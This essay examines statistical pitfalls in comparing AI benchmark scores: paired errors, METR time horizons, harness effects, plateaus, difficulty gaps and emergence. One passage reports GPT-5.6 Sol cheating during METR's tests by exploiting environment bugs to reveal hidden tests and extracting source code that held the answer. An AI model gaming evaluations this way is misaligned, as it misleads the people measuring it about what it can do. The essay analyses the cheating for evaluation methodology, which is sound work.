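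Correlated errors cancel completely in a ratio only if they are the same percentage size. If one score has an error of 40% and the other 10%, even perfect correlation leaves an error of 30% in the ratio. This often matters at the frontier, where the newest model tends to have the widest margin of error.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Errors move together mainly because models face the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually easy ones, every model scores too high. A paired comparison makes use of this by calculating the difference between two models on each question before averaging. The variance of that difference is

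$$\text{Var}[A - B] = \text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[B] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, B]$$

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one when the two models tend to do well on the same questions.

Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60. If they took different sets of questions, the standard error of the ten-point difference is 7 points, so the gap could easily be luck. But if they took the same questions, and the better model answered correctly every question the weaker one did, plus ten more, the standard error is only 3 points. The 90 questions on which the two agree add very little uncertainty. If the two models' successes on the same questions were unrelated, the standard error would still be 7 points.

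Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points. Wang also found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of a paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two similar models, this implies a correlation of 0.5 between their scores.

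A model often gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, which limits the correlation. This part of the error is independent between models, and testers can reduce it by averaging several attempts per question. Pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval to between 2 and 4 points.

The same methods apply to curves over training steps. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The drawback for detecting a jump is that averaging over checkpoints spreads a sudden rise across several points. Repeated attempts at a single checkpoint reduce the noise without spreading out the rise.

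Readers can't make a paired comparison from two published percentages, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers also publish the differences between models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between scores. Related questions need a further correction, because ten questions about one text provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions. A model that misreads the text may get all ten wrong.

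### When the difficulty of a question cancels

Pairing removes much of the luck in which questions a benchmark contains, but the size of the gap still depends on how hard they are. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, shows which comparison does not. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $d$, and sets the odds of a correct answer to $e^{\theta - d}$. If two models take the same question, the difficulty cancels in the ratio of their odds:

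$$\frac{p_A/(1 - p_A)}{p_B/(1 - p_B)} = \frac{e^{\theta_A - d}}{e^{\theta_B - d}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

In the following example, model A's odds are three times model B's on every question.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Hard question | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 1.67 | 2.33 |

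An odds ratio calculated from average scores, as in the last row, differs from the odds ratio that holds on each question, and in this example it is too low. The analyst can recover the right value by dividing the number of questions that only A gets right by the number that only B gets right. In the table, A alone succeeds with probability 0.375 on the easy question and 0.225 on the hard one, while B alone succeeds with probability 0.125 and 0.075. The ratio is 3 on each question and also for the totals, so the analyst doesn't need to know how difficult any question is.

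The cancellation depends on every question having the same discrimination, or steepness. In the two-parameter model that Kwa and colleagues compare with their own method, each task has its own discrimination $\alpha$, and the odds ratio becomes

$$e^{\alpha(\theta_A - \theta_B)}$$

The difficulty still cancels, but $\alpha$ does not. If $\alpha$ is 1 on one question and 2 on another, a lead in ability that gives an odds ratio of 3 on the first gives 9 on the second. An evaluator who switched from the first kind of question to the second between releases would see a jump caused by the change in the test.

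Taking a ratio of gains solves this problem too. On a single question, the gain in log-odds from model A to model B is $\alpha(\theta_B - \theta_A)$, and the gain from B to C is $\alpha(\theta_C - \theta_B)$. Dividing one by the other removes $\alpha$. An analyst can therefore compare two successive gains on the same material without knowing its difficulty or discrimination, if the logistic curve is right.

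In METR's horizon formula, two agents with the same slope $\beta$ have an odds ratio of $(h_A/h_B)^\beta$ on any task, so task length cancels. If their slopes differ, the odds ratio depends on task length. METR compared a version with one slope for all models against the standard version, in which each model has its own, by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The version with a common slope predicted better. With a common slope, the ratio of two models' 80% horizons equals the ratio of their 50% horizons, so one horizon could not jump while the other stayed flat.

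### Errors in human task times

METR thinks its human task times probably overstate the time an expert would need, because its contractors lacked the background knowledge that professionals have in their daily work. Suppose all the times are 50% too long. The predicted success rate depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length, so every fitted horizon is also 50% too long. True horizons of 60, 120 and 240 minutes become 90, 180 and 360, and each is still twice the one before.

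A common factor like this has little effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, to a horizon of one working month. At 3.2-fold growth a year, reaching that horizon would take about 4.8 years. Halving all horizons would add only 0.6 years, whereas if horizons took twice as long to double, the forecast would lengthen by another 4.8 years.

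Suppose instead that only the times for tasks longer than three hours are overstated, by 50%. The horizons become roughly 60, 120 and 360 minutes, so the growth factor rises from 2 to 3 and progress appears to have sped up. (In practice the two shorter horizons might also move a little, because METR fits each curve to tasks of all lengths.) If the next model's true horizon is 480 minutes, its measured horizon is 720 and the growth factor returns to 2, so the error has produced a false level shift. If the overstatement began at three hours and kept growing with task length, it would produce a false slope change.

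Kwa and colleagues found what looks like a real example in SWE-bench Verified, which includes estimates of how long each task would take an engineer familiar with the code. METR's contractors tried four tasks from the under-15-minute category and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of those times is 33 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues had assigned the category 3.9 minutes. On two tasks from the one-to-four-hour category, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

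So the estimates were too low mainly for easy tasks, which reduced the horizons of weak models. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about 6-fold on METR's own tasks but 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The estimates for the easiest tasks were too low by a factor of 8.4. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench horizon by this factor gives 7 minutes, close to its 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. Six tasks are not much evidence, and the two task sets differ in other ways, but an error of this size would be enough to explain most of the gap.

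In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of these had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the length of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

The direction of such an error is unclear. Kwa and colleagues averaged only successful human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks that most people failed. METR's analysis of March 2026 suggests an error in the opposite direction. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Because the measurements are so noisy, the tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance.

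To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little. METR regards this method as very uncertain. Its more cautious check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, reduced the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Both corrections are larger for the newest models, so they would lower the measured growth as well as the horizons themselves.

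Errors that vary with task length distort the long-run trend less than they distort a short-run change. METR argues that such errors would change the doubling time only slightly, because task lengths range over a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If the error grew from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of 2 on the longest, the measured range would be 14.3 doublings, and the estimated doubling time would be about 7% too short. If the same factor of 2 built up over only the last two true doublings, they would look like three.

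### How far the errors in METR's horizons are shared

Kwa and colleagues state that errors in the models' horizons are "highly correlated between models". Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain ones that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

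Data from Kwa and colleagues suggest a more moderate correlation. Across tasks, the success rates of two models had an average correlation of about 0.7, partly because all models do worse on longer tasks. When they compared each result with the success rate predicted from task length, the correlation was 0.38. This is an average over all pairs, including models of very different ability, and the correlation may well be higher between neighbouring frontier models.

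METR later wrote that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models. If that means 10–20% smaller, the formula for equal errors implies a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the two models' errors.

The exact value can decide whether a gain is distinguishable from chance. METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The newer model's horizon is 1.5 times as long. Applying the error formula to the logarithms gives these approximate intervals for the ratio:

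| Correlation of errors | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The correlation would have to exceed about 0.84 to rule out the two models being equal. METR advises against caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Errors that favour some models

Three changes to METR's analysis in 2026 affected some models' horizons more than others. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values, which made every curve too shallow. The shallower curves lengthened strong models' horizons, as Claude Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks had lengthened its own, but shortened those of weak models. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.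 If a recent model's horizon fell by 20% and an older one's stayed the same, METR had overstated the ratio between them by 25%, or about a third of a doubling.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect. METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. From the later GPT-4 version to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR considers the new suite better and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The old figures weren't necessarily wrong, but a chart that mixed the two suites could show a jump that doesn't appear on either suite alone.

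METR also re-estimated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since developers could have trained on them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. On the full suite, its horizon is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's horizon changed by no more than 10%, this ratio falls to between 1.3 and 1.6 on the private tasks.

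Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of public research-engineering tasks. On one task, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR concludes that the difference probably shows how much a few tasks can influence one model's horizon. If so, the improvement is real but covers a narrower range of tasks than the horizon alone would imply.

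Results varied most with how cheating was treated. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. For example, the model exploited bugs in the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and on one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
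|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model that never cheats gets the same horizon whether cheats are counted as failures, discarded or counted as successes, so the effect of this choice can't cancel when such a model is the reference. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol shows no advance if cheats count as failures, a 6-fold advance if they are discarded and an advance of more than 22-fold if they count as successes. Neither extreme is obviously right, because counting cheats as successes rewards the wrong skill, while counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Discarding them removes the data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval around that estimate.

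METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

### The same harness can treat models differently

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes its actions on and controls what it can remember. Models can respond differently to the same harness, even though testers often use one for all models to make the comparison fair. METR ran five models on its old tasks with both its old harness and its new one. In paired tests, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old harness. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.3 times that of o3 with the old harness and 2.1 times with the new one, although the change in Claude Sonnet 4.5's own performance was not significant. On the enlarged suite, METR found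 only very small differences for the three models it tested with both harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, gives a more extreme example. Its scores depend partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

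The gap between the harnesses depends on how much reasoning effort testers allow.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum more than triples the score with the Standard harness but barely changes it with the Provider Adapter, so the two columns do not differ by a constant factor or offset.

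Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the outlet's launch coverage made the same mistake. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, an 8-fold increase rather than a nearly 13-fold one, but still very large.

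Even this comparison is arguably not neutral. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with Astra.

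ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Either result can support a claim about a jump if the older model played the same games under the same conditions. For a general claim about capability, the jump should appear in both.

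### Small denominators and poor reference points

A ratio can mislead even when both scores are accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was a 19.5-fold improvement. Astra later scored 62.7%, an 8-fold improvement. Astra's ratio was smaller, but its gain was 54.9 points, compared with 7.4 for Sol. The larger ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the starting score, like the ratios of corrected scores near the guessing rate. If GPT-5.5 had scored 0.2%, Sol's ratio would have been twice as large.

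A reference score near the ceiling causes a similar problem, because no score can be more than about 1.05 times a reference of 95%, however capable the new model is. Switching to error rates removes this limit but brings back the problem of a small denominator. With the Provider Adapter, Astra fell 1.6 points short of a perfect score at medium effort and 0.1 points short at high effort, which would be a 16-fold improvement in error rate. At maximum effort it fell 1.4 points short, which would be a 14-fold deterioration from high effort. A reference in the middle of the scale avoids both problems, and reporting the two scores alongside the ratio lets readers see when the denominator is small.

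Ratios of gains remove systematic error well but are especially sensitive to random error. In the series 10, 20, 30 and 50, the last gain is twice the previous one. If the third release had scored 33 by luck, the last two gains would be 13 and 17, and their ratio would be 1.3. If it had scored 27, the gains would be 7 and 23, and the ratio would be 3.3. An error in the third score raises one gain and lowers the other, so the errors in the two gains are negatively correlated, which increases the error in their ratio. Fitting each slope to several releases reduces the problem because each score then has less influence.

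The ratio of two slopes is least reliable when a rise follows a nearly flat stretch. Suppose progress was 1 point a year before a breakpoint, with a standard error of 1 point, and 10 points a year afterwards. The slope ratio is 10, but it would be 5 if the earlier rate were 2, and 100 if the earlier rate were 0.1. If the earlier rate could have been zero, the ratio has no upper limit. The difference between the slopes stays between 8 and 10 points a year across these cases, so it describes the change much more reliably.

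## What a plateau can and cannot show

A nearly flat stretch before a rise makes the slope ratio unreliable but a step much easier to establish. If scores stay near 30 for five releases and near 50 for the next five, the size of the step is the difference between the two averages. If scores are rising both before and after the step, the analyst also has to estimate the slopes and extend the earlier trend line to the breakpoint. With five equally accurate scores on each side, estimating the slopes roughly doubles the standard error of the step.

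A jump between two flat stretches also remains visible after a change of scale. If a series rises at every step, a suitable scale can make the rises equal and remove the jump. No scale can do this to 30, 30, 30, 50, 50 and 50, because equal scores remain equal after any conversion. Analysts using different scales will therefore agree on where the rise happened, even if they disagree about its size.

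All this assumes that equal scores mean equal capability. Often they don't, because a score can stand still while models improve.

### A procedure for testing a plateau

The analyst first decides which releases belong to each stretch, preferably using something other than the scores, such as the date of a new training method. This is because a series of 20 releases contains 16 runs of five consecutive releases, and some may look flat by chance.

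The next step is to estimate the slope of each stretch and its uncertainty. For $n$ equally spaced scores, each with a standard error of $e$, the standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{n(n^2 - 1)/12}}$$

With five scores, this is about a third of $e$.

Then comes a test of whether the slope is close enough to zero. Failing to find a slope is not enough, because noisy data can hide a steep one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst states a margin in advance, say one point per release, and accepts the stretch as flat only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope lies within that margin. (This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a steeper rise and one against a steeper fall.)

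The table applies the test to ten made-up scores, first assuming a benchmark with 1,000 questions and then one with 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 29, 31, 30, 29, 31 | 50, 49, 51, 50, 50 |
| Slope per release | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 90% interval with 1,000 questions | −0.55 to 0.95 | −0.72 to 0.92 |
| 90% interval with 100 questions | −2.2 to 2.6 | −2.5 to 2.7 |

Neither slope differs significantly from zero on either test. But only the longer test shows that the stretches are flat within the margin. On the shorter one, the first stretch could be rising by 2.5 points per release, or 10 points from its first score to its last. (These intervals treat the errors as independent. If all the models answer the same questions, the true intervals are probably narrower.)

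On the longer test, the two stretches average 30 and 50, a difference of 20 points with a standard error of about 1 point. If scores had drifted upwards throughout by a full point per release, the most the margin allows, they would have gained five points between the middle of one stretch and the middle of the other. Drift within the margin therefore explains at most about a quarter of the step.

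The last step is to check that the benchmark could have registered a change, since even a broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees would produce a flat curve. One way is to find two models that both score in the flat range but clearly differ on another measure of the same skill. If the benchmark can't separate them, the plateau is weak evidence about capability.

### A model case from particle physics

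Particle physics offers an unusually clear example of plateaus with steps between them. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, the two can annihilate and their energy can turn into new particles. Sometimes these are a muon, which is a heavier relative of the electron, and its antiparticle. Sometimes they are a quark and an antiquark, which quickly turn into hadrons, the particles that quarks make up. Physicists study the ratio of the two processes:

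$$R = \frac{\sigma(e^+e^- \to \text{hadrons})}{\sigma(e^+e^- \to \mu^+\mu^-)}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is a cross section, which measures how likely a process is, rather than the logistic function. The number of events of each kind is the cross section multiplied by the luminosity, which reflects the intensity of the beams and how long they run. *Introduction to Perturbative QCD*, a set of lectures on the theory of quarks, points out that errors in the luminosity cancel in the ratio because both processes share it. The ratio also removes a steep trend. Well away from the thresholds, both cross sections fall to about a quarter each time the collision energy doubles, so the hadron production cross section alone would show no plateaus.

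In the simplest theory, each kind of quark that the collision has enough energy to produce adds three times the square of its electric charge to $R$. The factor of three is there because every quark comes in three varieties, called colours. Zhao, in *R-values in Low Energy e+e− Annihilation*, gives the sums, first for the three lightest quarks, then with the charm quark and finally with the bottom quark:

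$$3\left(\tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 2, \qquad 2 + 3 \cdot \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{10}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{10}{3} + 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{11}{3}$$

Physicists have measured all three plateaus. The first value in the table below is an average that *Effects of S-wave thresholds* cites. The second comes from *A Measurement of the Total Cross Section for e+e− → hadrons*, by Ammar, Baringer and colleagues, and the third comes from the lectures. Energies are in gigaelectronvolts (GeV).

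| Heaviest available quark | Simple prediction | Measured | Energy of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 2 | 2.22 ± 0.09 | about 3.66 GeV |
| Charm | 3.33 | 3.56 ± 0.07 | 10.52 GeV |
| Bottom | 3.67 | about 3.9 | 34 GeV |

The measured values are 6% to 11% higher than the simple theory predicts. Quarks can also emit gluons, the carriers of the strong force, which raises hadron production by about 5% at 34 GeV and explains most of the discrepancy there. This correction shrinks slowly as the energy rises, so even these plateaus are only approximately flat. The Particle Data Group's *σ and R in e+e− Collisions* (2020) plots the simple prediction with the world's data but describes its curves as "an educative guide". The plateau heights are still informative, because the measurements rule out the values of 0.67, 1.11 and 1.22 that the simple theory would predict without the three colours.

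Between the plateaus, $R$ has peaks and valleys because the new quarks form short-lived bound states, called resonances, near each threshold. According to *Effects of S-wave thresholds*, the dip between 4.19 and 4.25 GeV is about as deep as if charm production had stopped completely, so anyone who measured only there could miss the step. *Rhad*, which describes a program for calculating $R$, places the regions where the standard calculation fails at about 3.73 to 4.8 GeV for charm and 10.52 to 11.2 GeV for bottom. Physicists can measure the plateau heights outside these regions. An analyst of AI scores may also want to leave out the releases around a breakpoint, but this is rarely practical with only a handful of releases.

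The charm step is easier to see than the bottom step, because charm raises the predicted ratio by 67% and bottom by only 10%. Zhao reports that older experiments between the two thresholds had normalisation errors of 5–10%, which shift all of an experiment's values by the same percentage. If different laboratories measured the plateaus below and above the bottom threshold, such errors could hide the step or produce a false one. A single experiment that measures both plateaus avoids this problem, because the shared error cancels when they are compared.

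A plateau can have the wrong height even when the underlying quantity is steady. *Measurement of sigma_Total in e+e- Annihilations Below 10.56 GeV* (Stone, 2007) describes the CLEO experiment's measurements of $R$ at seven energies between 6.964 and 10.538 GeV, with an error below 2%. *Quest for precision in hadronic cross sections at low energy* (2009) finds that CLEO's values agree with those of two other experiments but clearly conflict with older data from the Mark I detector.

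The ratio also does not remove every error. The BESIII Collaboration (2021), in *Measurement of the Cross Section for e+e− → hadrons*, divided by a calculated muon cross section instead of counting muons. The luminosity therefore did not cancel, so the physicists measured it separately, using collisions in which the electron and positron only scattered. They also used simulations to estimate how many hadron events the detector missed. The total uncertainty was still below 3% at all 14 energies, and most of it was systematic.

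Quark theory predicts the height of each plateau and roughly where it should begin and end, so physicists can check a flat stretch against a prediction. No theory predicts plateau heights for AI. If scores on a benchmark settle at 50%, researchers have only the data to judge whether that is a natural level or a quirk of the questions. Physicists can also take more data at the same energy, but nobody can add models to a past year. The case for a plateau in AI therefore depends much more on showing that the test could detect progress.

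### Floors and ceilings

A test can't measure progress among models that fail every question. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

A large capability gain can go undetected when scores are near zero. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, the logistic curve gives models with ECI values of 110 and 120 expected scores of 0.06% and 0.5%. That ten-point ECI gap is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but on a test of 100 independent questions, both models would more likely than not score exactly zero. On a test with 43 problems, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

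If progress continues, the scores eventually leave the floor, and the chart then shows a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. The plateau doesn't show how fast the models were improving, so it can't be used as the baseline for judging whether the rise was a sudden jump.

Ceilings cause the same problem at the top of the scale, and they can be well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no correct solution could pass those tests and all the other problems were sound, scores would level off at around 84%.

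The 84% ceiling is only approximate. A flawed test may reject some correct solutions and accept others, and a model that has memorised the expected solution can pass it. A score well above 84% would therefore be a reason to check how the model achieved it.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, the ceiling would have been 58%. Some probably didn't, so the actual ceiling was likely higher.

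Correcting a flawed benchmark gives strong models points they should have received on the old version, so a chart that mixes scores from both versions can show a false plateau followed by a false step. Retesting some of the older models on the corrected version would reveal this.

### Scores carried forward between releases

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 30 on 1 January, and the next record, 50, comes on 1 July. A chart that carries the best score forward shows 181 days at 30. A slope test on these daily values gives a slope of zero with no scatter, so the stretch counts as flat under any margin, even though all 181 values come from one measurement.

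How much a flat stretch shows depends on how many models could have broken the record. If eight developers released serious competitors during those months and none scored above 30, the flat stretch is good evidence that progress on the benchmark had stalled. The same flat stretch is no evidence of a stall if nobody released anything. An analyst should therefore test for a plateau using the scores of all the models built to compete at the frontier, counting each model once.

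### Gaps in the difficulty of questions

A plateau can also appear in the middle of the scale, far from any floor or ceiling, if a benchmark has no questions of medium difficulty. Take a test with two equally large groups of questions, one at difficulty −2 and one at +2, all with a discrimination of 4. For a model with ability $\theta$, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(\theta + 2)}} + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(\theta - 2)}}\right]$$

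Now suppose ability rises by one unit with each release. The last two columns show what would happen if the questions were less discriminating, or if there were a third group of equal size at difficulty 0.

| Ability | Easy group | Hard group | Score | Score if discrimination is 1 | Score with a third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| −2 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 26% | 17% |
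| −1 | 98% | 0% | 49% | 39% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 61% | 67% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 86% | 99% |

The score climbs to 49%, almost stops and then climbs again, even though progress is steady. The three middle scores rise by only about 0.9 points per release, so with enough questions they would pass the equivalence test with a one-point margin. If developers released only the models at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the scores would be 1%, 49%, 51% and 99%, which would look like two breakthroughs with a stall between them.

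With a discrimination of 1, the plateau disappears because each group responds to a much wider range of ability. The third group removes it too, at least at these seven abilities. (Smaller flat stretches remain between the groups and would show up if releases came more often.)

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyse such gaps in general terms in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place a benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and give each question the same weight, which defines a measure over difficulty. A model's score is its success rate at each question's difficulty, averaged over all the questions. The maximum gap is the longest interval on the scale that contains no questions.

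They then ask whether a statistical test could detect a model's improvement of at least some fixed amount across an interval of difficulty. If the interval is no wider than the maximum gap, it may fit inside the gap, and the model's results on every question stay the same. In this worst case, the chance of detecting the improvement is no higher than the test's false-alarm rate, no matter how often testers repeat the questions. If the interval is wider than the gap, it must contain at least one question, and the chance of detection approaches 100% with enough repetitions.

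This result is more severe than the two-group example. There, a gain in ability slightly improves results on all questions, so enough repetitions would eventually reveal the rise from 49% to 51%. Sun and colleagues are concerned with progress that a benchmark misses, and they allow improvements that affect only some levels of difficulty. A staircase requires the further assumption that models master questions roughly in order of difficulty and so have to cross the gap at some point.

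Gaps are common. Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulty in 25 benchmarks, using the results of at least 12 models on each. Eight of the benchmarks had a maximum gap of 0.10 or more. The largest, 0.217, was in AMC23, a set of 40 school competition problems. In the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, the five largest gaps together covered half the range of difficulty.

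Small benchmarks will have large gaps by chance. If the difficulties of 30 questions were drawn uniformly at random, the largest gap would average about 0.13, and the largest gaps in three editions of AIME were between 0.12 and 0.18. For HumanEval's 164 questions, the expected figure is only about 0.03, but the largest gap was 0.165. A few questions that are much easier or harder than the rest could produce such a gap, but it would lie near one end of the scale, where it is less likely to interrupt a rising curve. Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to the same range, so a gap of 0.1 may correspond to very different amounts of ability on two benchmarks.

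One proposal is to fill gaps in difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing questions until they have the right difficulty. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Testers then have to run older models on the new questions too.

Results on individual questions can reveal a gap without any estimate of difficulty. In the middle of the two-group example, models get nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, so a slightly better model would improve on hardly any of them. A plateau is more convincing if models succeed on many questions between, say, 20% and 80% of the time, and those rates stay the same from release to release. On a question with a discrimination of 1 and a success rate of 50%, one extra unit of ability would raise the rate to 73%, and testers would easily notice a rise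 that large across a few hundred such questions.

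## Jumps made by the scoring rule and jumps that survive a change of rule

Gaps in a benchmark's difficulty can make steady progress look like a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and so can the scoring rule. "Emergent abilities" typically show this shape, with scores staying near zero before they rise. Since 2022, researchers have disputed how many of these rises come from the models and how many from the scoring.

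### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. They plotted scores against training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and collected dozens of cases in which performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted these rises.

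| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Each row gives the scale at which the ability first appeared. The last row covers Word in Context, on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers thought its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded because it was larger, without the architectural changes they had suggested.

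Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower these scales. The gaps in size between models were also large. PaLM beat chance on Word in Context at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion, and nobody had trained a version in between.

Wei and colleagues themselves asked whether the scoring rule explained the jumps. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they also measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. The loss was already improving among small models whose scores were flat. They still didn't think scoring fully explained the jumps, because the same pattern appears on classification tasks, where there are no long answers to get partly right. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would jump.

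### How exact match creates a steep rise

Suppose the right answer to a question is 20 tokens long. (A token is a word, part of a word, or a digit or two.) Under exact match, an answer earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$. A per-token accuracy of 90% gives a score of about 12%, 95% gives 36%, and 99% gives 82%.

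The slope of this function is $20p^{19}$. One more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the score when accuracy is near 70%, and about 7.5 points when it is near 95%.

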